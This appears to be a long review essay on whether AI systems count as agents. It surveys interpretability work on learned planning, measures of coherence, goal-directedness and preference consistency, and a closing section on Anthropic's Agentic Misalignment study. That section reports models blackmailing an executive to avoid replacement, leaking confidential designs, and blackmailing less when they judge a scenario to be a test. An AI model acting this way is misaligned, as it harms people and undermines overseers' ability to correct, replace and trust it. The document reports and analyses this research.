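In 2019, Arthur Guez and co-authors trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding it for success, without giving it a simulator in which to try out moves. It still behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to process the board before moving, though extra processing could help for reasons other than planning.

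In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this type. For each square, they used one probe to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to read the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activations for a single square, so it could hardly have computed the answer itself.

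Across the whole board, the readings formed connected routes. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes better predicted its later actions.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. The player took the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed. With two routes for a box, the intervention worked 56 to 81 per cent of the time. Random patterns of similar size worked 4 to 34 per cent of the time.

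*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network builds its routes. Some of its activations form maps of the board, each marking the squares where a box or the player should move in a certain direction. The connections between the maps extend a route one square at a time, straight on or round a corner. A wall produces negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

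The network had 96 such maps, and Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of them as storing routes. Erasing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing a random 37 of the route maps reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

Knowing the mechanism let the researchers make predictions that the training reward alone would not have suggested. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target first, although the reward's small penalty for every step might suggest that it compares lengths. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They also got a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 board by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

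Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and co-authors' term for a trained system that is itself an optimizer. The network certainly compares options, but it is less clear that it represents its objective explicitly, since it favors short routes only because they connect sooner. The same mechanism appeared in four more networks that the team trained separately. However, all five had the same design and played the same game, so they are much less informative than five different kinds of network would be.

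### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network from Leela, a strong chess program, without the conventional search through possible moves that Leela normally combines with it. The study uses tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

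They then patched the activations for individual squares. Patching the square where a later move in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on whether the network chose the right first move. So did blocking a single connection that seemed to carry information about later moves. They didn't work out the network's algorithm or test whether it compares different lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible move sequences. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

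Even when the network looks ahead, it may not play the move its look-ahead favours. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead. A network's look-ahead might find that giving up the queen wins, but a general tendency to keep the queen could still stop the network from playing the move. So to predict a system's behaviour, we need to know how much influence its search has, as well as that it contains one.

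### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Haiku's next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before Haiku began that line, its activations contained a representation of "rabbit".

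When the researchers suppressed this representation, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. They could also insert a non-rhyming word, such as "green", and make the line end with it. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine. They steered 23 openly available models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, by adding a pattern for a different rhyme near the end of the first line. Before steering, one model wrote a line ending in "true joy will sing". When it was steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

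Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a much less general conclusion after testing models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those for a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, at best 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer.

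The two studies differ mostly in what they count as a plan. In the models where the line break had no effect, changing the activations for the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues often steered at that word. But this can work even if the model has no plan. The model could generate most of the second line without using the rhyme, then use the activations for the first line's last word to pick a word that matches. Changing those activations would then change the rhyme.

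Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen-3 models do roughly this. Partway through the second line, the model detects that the line is about to end, which causes it to retrieve the sound it has to match from the earlier text. They also steered models towards a new rhyme and checked whether the preceding words changed to make it more natural. The new words made the target rhyme no easier to produce than the original ones had, so there was little sign of backward planning.

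Maar and colleagues report some evidence on the other side. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to finish them. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. That could be evidence of backward planning, but it could also be partly due to the topic, since a line about darkness may well end in "night" even when no rhyme is needed.

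The Qwen-3 models showed the clearest planning over a much shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it outputs "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its representation of the coming noun lowered that accuracy.

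### Does a prompt train the model?

A dispute about how language models learn from examples shows how hard it can be to establish that two systems share a mechanism. If you show a model a few reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", it can often label the next one correctly, even though its parameters don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2022 and 2023, several groups argued that models do this by running gradient descent internally.

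The idea is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and we want to predict the output for 3. Ordinary gradient descent might start with the rule "multiply by w", with w = 0. The average slope of the error is then

½ × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = −5

A step of size 0.2 in the opposite direction changes w to 1, which gives a prediction of 3.

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can get the same answer without changing any parameters. Its attention layers combine information from different parts of the prompt, giving each part a weight. Suppose a simplified layer multiplies each example's output by its input and by the new input, adds the results and multiplies by 0.1:

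0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

A second layer can perform a second step, which brings the prediction to 4.5. The right answer is 6. Johannes von Oswald and co-authors showed how to set a transformer's parameters so that it does this. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that experiments suggest transformers learn to implement gradient descent when trained on random problems of this kind.

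In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that this evidence comes from networks trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models learn mainly by predicting ordinary text. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some parameter tables to be zero, a far higher share than in the real model.

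Shen and colleagues also compared how language models behave when they learn from examples in a prompt with how gradient descent behaves. Gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. LLaMA-7B also gave different answers when the researchers trained it on the examples by gradient descent than when they put the same examples in its prompt.

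Some of these objections are stronger than others. The empty tables count against one construction, but a network could implement gradient descent in another way. A defender can answer the objection about order by appealing to versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time and do depend on order, but this gives up the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis, and researchers are still developing it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for example, proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by a related method, kernel gradient descent.

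The original argument used evidence from one kind of network to draw a conclusion about another, which is like inferring that nephrite is green because jadeite is. Even if language models run gradient descent internally, this wouldn't imply that they have goals. Taufeeque and colleagues note that fitting a line to examples isn't agentic behaviour, although a system that does it by gradient descent meets the narrow definition of an optimizer.

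### Is search worth its cost?

Hubinger and co-authors argued that training on tasks that require very complicated behaviour may produce internal search, because training tends to favour simple solutions. In a board game, for example, an instruction to look for a winning move is much shorter than a list of the right moves for every position.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, replies that short programs can take a lot of computation to run. An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The instructions fit on one line, but sorting ten cards this way would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and training favors parameters that make the best use of it. Computation used to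 evaluate bad options isn't available for recognizing good ones directly, so training may well produce a large collection of rules of thumb instead of a search.

The essay allows an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving randomly generated mazes. Sokoban looks like one, because every level is different and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. So the essay correctly suggested where researchers would find search, although Guez's experiments had already hinted at it. The suggestion came from thinking about the task and the computing budget, and classing the network as an optimizer would not have shown anyone where to look.

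The argument also weakens the comparison with human brains. A genome is small, so it could only encode a compact description of the brain, which would have favoured short algorithms like search. Networks have billions of parameters and don't have the same limit.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that the essay's idea of search is too narrow. He uses "search" to mean general problem solving, which takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan. People do this while examining very few candidate plans, because they break problems into parts and use analogies. These methods work on many problems and take far less computation than trying every plan. The essay's author replied that this isn't very much like search.

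The choice of definition affects what we can predict. The Sokoban network compares several routes, as the essay's definition requires, but researchers have only shown it doing this to decide where to move boxes and the player. That gives little reason to expect a network could apply its search to a completely new goal. Only search in Wentworth's sense would support that prediction, and that kind of search matters most for the worry about systems pursuing the wrong objective.

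Hanna and Ameisen note that when a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted, so a failure to plan has few consequences. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so training may favor planning more. The limit on computation applies to each token separately, so a model that writes out its reasoning can try one approach, detect that it fails and try another. Much of the search then takes place in the text.

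### One mechanism or several?

| System | What it represents in advance | Effect of changing this | Does it compare options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban networks | Routes for the player and the boxes | They follow a different route | Yes, competing routes suppress one another |
| Leela's chess network | Later moves in the best line | It often loses the right first move | It considers several lines, by an unknown method |
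| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Possible rhyming words | The whole line changes | Unclear |
| Gemma-3-27B | The rhyme, at the line break | The rhyme changes, up to 63 per cent of the time | Not shown |
| Qwen-3 (14 billion parameters) | The noun after "a" or "an" | It chooses "an" less reliably | Not shown |

In each of these systems, something that represents a later result affects what the system does earlier, but the mechanisms seem to differ. Routes in the Sokoban networks spread from square to square across a map of the board. In Gemma-3-27B, a few components called attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

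Even within one model, the mechanisms differ. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models use different circuits for articles and for couplets, and describe the models' abilities as "piecemeal". On this evidence, planning looks like a functional kind whose members do similar jobs in different ways. If we learned that one of these systems planned, we could predict that interfering with its plan would change its behaviour, but not that it would build plans as the Sokoban network does or prefer whichever plan is complete first.

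Some behavior that looks like planning is habit. For example, the Qwen-3 models write good couplets by looking back for a rhyme, without planning the line. Leela's network seems to combine look-ahead with learned preferences, so there may be no single answer to whether it "really" searches.

There is some evidence that language models use a common mechanism for many tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small set of a model's representations is available for flexible reasoning, while much more processing happens automatically. The model can describe what is in this set and change it on request. If planning for different tasks always used this set, evidence about one task would be more relevant to another. But the model could still plan in different ways for different tasks while using the same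 set.

Failures to find planning are weaker evidence than successes. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui already knew that the line break influenced the rhyme. Replacing the output of one attention head at a time had no measurable effect, and replacing the top two or three together did almost nothing. Replacing the top five made the model switch rhymes 46 per cent of the time. Someone who had stopped at three heads might have concluded that the heads weren't involved. Even in the small Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 maps.

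Researchers still cannot fully explain how the largest models work. Anthropic's interpretability team says it has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, towards work that can help with safety sooner (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

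Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The experiments that failed to find planning used much weaker models, mostly writing couplets. They give us hardly any reason to think that a model like Mythos doesn't search internally when working on a difficult problem.

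## Evidence from surveys and measurements of behaviour

If Slater is right that a category only needs properties that reliably occur together, we can test "agent" without looking inside networks. Many arguments about advanced AI assume that intelligence, coherence and stable goals go together, so a more capable system would pursue its goals more consistently. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people to judge a wide range of entities and by measuring how language models behave.

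### A survey of 60 entities

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, ran a small pilot survey with volunteers who had worked in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed organisms, well-known people, institutions and AI models, 60 in all. Five raters ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the raters the hypothesis and gave each of them the list in a random order.

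Within each of three groups (living things, institutions and AI models), the entities that seemed smarter to one set of raters seemed less coherent to the other. But the groups differed in coherence at the same level of judged intelligence, and AI models seemed far less coherent than living things. So to predict an entity's coherence ranking, we would need to know both its group and how intelligent it seemed. The differences between groups may be partly an artefact, since at least one rater ranked every organization above every individual human in intelligence, on the grounds that organizations are made of people.

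The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The survey described coherence in three ways: behaving as if optimizing a single fixed utility function, having a self-consistent set of goals, and not being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the third differs from the other two. A woman who cares about her children, her job and her choir doesn't have one simple goal, but she may organize her week so that none interferes with the others. Someone who keeps joining a gym and giving up has a simple goal and undermines it.

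The disagreement suggests that different raters used "coherence" to mean different properties. Averaging their rankings can still reveal a trend, but we can't tell which property declines as intelligence rises. If raters were mostly judging how easily they could sum up an entity's behaviour, the result is unsurprising, because a crow does many more things than a sea anemone.

The choice of examples could also have produced part of the trend. People may mostly think of institutions that are very capable or very single-minded. The less capable institutions they think of would then tend to be more single-minded, even if the two properties were unrelated among institutions in general.

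### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and co-authors measured something narrower, which is whether a model makes the same error each time it attempts a task. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

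Suppose three coding agents each try to fix a program 30 times, and two automatic tests check every attempt. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes one test and fails the other | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 15 attempts out of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes each test in 27 attempts out of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

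The first two agents pass equally often, but the first one's failures are completely predictable. The third agent is by far the most reliable. It also has the highest error-incoherence, because under the formula, an agent with the same chance of passing every test has an error-incoherence equal to that chance.

Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They used a probability-based version for multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and for safety questions, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

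On every type of task, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. One commenter on the LessWrong essay called this trivially obvious, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But those mistakes could still be consistent. A model may choose the same tempting wrong answer to a hard question every time, which would count as bias.

For each question, the researchers compared the attempts in which a model reasoned for longer than its median with those in which it reasoned for less. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation either. Long reasoning might cause the incoherence, or a model might reason for longer when it is already confused. The effect of reasoning budgets favours the second explanation. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning in a model's settings, accuracy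 improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 75 per cent. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and error-incoherence to about 23 per cent. So the score depends on whether we count the agent as the model alone or as the model plus a program that combines its answers. Combining attempts isn't always possible, since an agent that has deleted a file may not be able to try again.

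### Larger models and imitation optimizers

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become more incoherent on the hardest questions.

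Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moved a point in tiny steps towards the lowest part of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. The transformers learned to predict each step from the point's current position. The researchers then ran them for 2,048 steps from thousands of starting points. The models always chose their most probable output, so the variance here came from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same one.

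The larger transformers ended closer to the minimum, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If so, two things we expect of an optimizer, having an objective and pursuing it reliably, can develop at different rates.

However, the experiment does not show that these transformers represent an objective or compare options, as the narrow definition of an optimizer requires. They may only have learned which step usually follows which position. They also trained on positions that the real optimizer had reached, so they had little practice recovering from their own mistakes. Flint defines optimizing systems by their ability to recover from disturbance, so the experiment may be better evidence about imitation than about optimizers.

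### The dispute over "incoherence"

The paper originally called its measure "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that people normally mean something else by the word, and that the paper's conclusions depend on confusing the two meanings. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because variance accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of its error. We couldn't infer from this that it would be bad at pursuing goals that conflict with ours. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure.

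A commenter adds that behaving unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock, paper, scissors player has to vary their moves, and a novelist doesn't want a writing assistant that suggests the same plot every time.

The essay makes several other objections:

- The results about size are mixed, and if anything lean towards larger models being more consistent. Gemma 3's error-incoherence on general knowledge fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.
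- Bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The small transformers missed the minimum because they were bad at the task, which tells us little about systems that are good at pursuing something else.
- The paper more or less assumes that models won't deceive their testers. A system that hid its aims could make ordinary, scattered mistakes throughout its testing.
- It is unreasonable to treat the 2023 survey as a separate line of evidence. At most, the survey shows that what its raters called coherence is unrelated to the ability to do harm.

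Hägele and co-authors also argue that we should expect incoherence because systems that optimize a fixed objective are a tiny share of all possible dynamical systems. The essay quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Developers train models to do useful things rather than picking them at random. Thorstad objected to the power-seeking theorems for a similar reason, although the random draws in those theorems made AI look more dangerous, not less.

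One commenter defended the paper, arguing that some theories of AI risk do predict consistent errors. If a system became good at achieving things in general before it acquired the right goal, it would fail in the same way each time, like the CoinRun agent that kept running to the right. Finding that errors are mostly inconsistent would count against those theories. This argument seems right, but the same commenter thought a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI.

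The research team accepted part of the criticism in its reply. It said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as making few errors, or making related errors within a single attempt. It also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

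Hägele and colleagues then revised their wording. The current paper uses "error-incoherence", and their updated blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. They call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. The paper's abstract still says that future AI systems are "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal". That goes well beyond the measurements, because nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the paper says that its training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may become consistently wrong.

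### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct way to measure goals. It starts from Dennett's idea that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares predictions that assume the system pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill best fits its behaviour, to predictions that assume it chooses at random.

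Their example is a mouse that can go left or right and heads towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. If we assume that it wants the cheese, the best we can do is to give "towards the cheese" a probability of 0.8. Scoring these predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, we get an average of

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Predicting at random would score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

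The measure gave sensible results in a small grid world. Scores fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. They also fell when the target area grew, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

The result depends heavily on which goals we consider. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be pointless. If we leave out the goal a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

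The measure also can't separate effort from ability. A mouse with no sense of smell might find the cheese only half the time and score zero, however much it wanted to eat.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved:

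goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (full use of abilities − random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In this invented example, its towers would average 15 centimetres if it chose at random and 17 if it fully used its abilities, and they actually average 16.5. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.75. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

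The researchers estimated each model's abilities from its performance on parts of the task. For example, the model could measure blocks any number of times, but each measurement was noisy, so it needed several to get a good estimate. All eight models tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

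The models' ranking on goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across four tasks. It also largely matched how often they rebuilt a tower that fell down, although the Gemini models were an exception. This is some of the best evidence that goal-directedness is a projectible property, because a model's score on one task helped predict its score on others. The scores also differed from plain ability. GPT-4o moved blocks almost perfectly when that was its only task, but was no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

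All the tasks involved stacking blocks, though. Everitt and colleagues say a thorough test would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas. They also measured only how well a model pursued the goal in its instructions. A model whose training rewarded short answers might stop measuring early to pursue that other goal, which would look the same as a lack of effort. The models they tested are now old, so we can infer little about current models from their scores.

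Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that irrelevant objects can affect a model's behaviour too. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way across small grids. It did equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid, and it succeeded every time when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

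We could say that the model has a weak second goal of collecting keys, or that it associates keys with this kind of puzzle. The two descriptions fit these runs equally well but would predict different behaviour if, say, collecting the key carried a penalty. Arghal and colleagues also used probes to recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and found that its moves broadly fitted this map. Such probes can help show whether a bad move came from a mistaken belief about where the goal was, which behaviour alone often can't.

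### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a language model's preferences fit together. They took 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question several times and in both orders, then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

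Φ( (μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has a utility of 1, y has a utility of 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. Circular preferences, which money pumps exploit, became rare, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent if choices were random. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

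The study treats a model's growing decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are becoming complete, but a model might answer confidently only because it had to choose "A" or "B". To detect preferential gaps, we would need to test how the models respond when a small bonus is added to one option.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a related test. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to the original, it should prefer the improved version to B. This is a harder test than fitting utilities to a fixed list, because the preferences have to extend to new cases. The study found that current models are less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and that whether a model reasoned before answering affected its coherence more than its size did.

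The way researchers ask also affects the answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that choices between two options are very sensitive to framing and may not generalize. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which people use a model reshapes its preferences. Results from earlier questionnaires also shifted when researchers changed the language or the order of the questions.

Newer models still look consistent when they choose between descriptions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. But it also reports that these preferences fail to act as incentives. A model could consistently say that it would rather save tigers than pandas, yet work no harder when tigers were at stake. *The Innate Economic Preferences of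 Language Models* (2026) similarly found few circular preferences in economic choices, but the models did not reliably ignore economically irrelevant features of a question.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models from ten companies by making them carry out the tasks they chose, rather than relying on what they said. It found that they all had similar preferences. This similarity may let us predict another language model's preferences, but the 20 models are weaker evidence about agents in general than 20 independent examples would be. Mazeika and co-authors also found that larger models' preferences were more alike, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause.

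### Do the measures agree?

These measures do not all change in the same direction as systems become more capable, which is evidence against intelligence, coherence and stable goals forming a single cluster.

| Study | What it measures | How this changes with capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | Raters' impressions of coherence | Falls within each group |
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error that varies between attempts | Falls on easy questions, level or rising on hard ones |
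| MacDermott and colleagues | How well a goal predicts behaviour | Not tested on language models |
| Everitt and colleagues | Use of existing abilities for a given goal | No strong relationship |
| Mazeika and colleagues | How well choices fit one ranking | Rises |
| *Incoherent Values?* | Whether preferences extend to varied options | Depends more on reasoning than on size |

These results are compatible because they concern different properties. A coding agent might always prefer a working program to a broken one, try as hard as it can, and still fail in a different way each time. It would have consistent preferences, high goal-directedness and high error-incoherence.

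The studies also mostly tested different models, so we can't check whether a model that scores high on one measure tends to score high on the rest. To check that, we would need to run every test on the same large set of models.

For now, the evidence supports predictions within each kind of test better than predictions from one kind to another. If a model takes too few measurements in one block-stacking task, it will probably do the same in the next. If we know how it ranks a list of outcomes, we can predict most of its choices between other pairs from that list. But we can't infer from its consistent answers or its scattered errors whether it will stick to one goal throughout a long task.

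## Evidence from AI agents in use: do findings carry over between models

If "agent" supports predictions anywhere, findings should carry over from one language-model agent to another, because these agents are built in similar ways and often do the same jobs. A finding that doesn't carry over from Claude to Gemini is unlikely to carry over from humans to either.

### Sixteen models in the same office

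*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an assistant with access to a fictional company's email and instructions to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals. The researchers never suggested blackmail, but they wrote the story so that nothing else seemed likely to prevent the replacement. They ran each model 100 times.

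In a second version, the replacement had the same goals, and nobody had given the model a goal to protect. In a third scenario, nobody threatened the model, but it could leak a military contractor's secret designs to a rival that shared the model's goal.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict (%) | Blackmail: threat only (%) | Leak: goal conflict only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
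| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
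| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

Forecasting each model's rate in the first column from the average of the other fifteen gives a mean error of 30 percentage points. Knowing the developer hardly helps. For the twelve models that shared a developer with at least one other model in the study, forecasting from the average of that developer's other models gives a mean error of 25 points, compared with 27 when using the average of all the other models.

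A model's behaviour in one scenario is also only a rough guide to its behaviour in another. The correlation between the first and third columns is 0.46. Qwen3 hardly ever blackmailed anyone but usually leaked the designs, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite.

Less precise forecasts carry over between models much better. Fifteen of the 16 models blackmailed the executive at least once, and the other, Llama 4 Maverick, did so 12 per cent of the time after a small addition to the prompt. With neither the threat nor the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone and only one run leaked anything. Adding the goal conflict to the threat raised the blackmail rate for every model except Llama, which stayed at zero. The size of the increase differed widely between models. It was 10 percentage points for Claude Opus 4 and 80 for GPT-4.1.

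So before testing a seventeenth model from 2025, you could have predicted that it would probably blackmail someone under enough pressure and would very rarely do so otherwise. You couldn't have predicted whether it would blackmail someone in 10 per cent of runs under pressure or 90. Comparing the models' rates is also risky, because the researchers had adjusted the prompts to provoke Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. If they had adjusted the prompts for GPT-4o instead, they might have found a scenario that provoked it.

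### The next generation

Predictions about later models went wrong in a different way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests. Someone who expected Claude Opus 4's successors to behave as it did would have been badly wrong, partly because publishing the result gave developers a reason to train against the behaviour.

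It is less clear how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs it classified as real and 6.5 per cent of those it classified as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was zero in the original scenario, but rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

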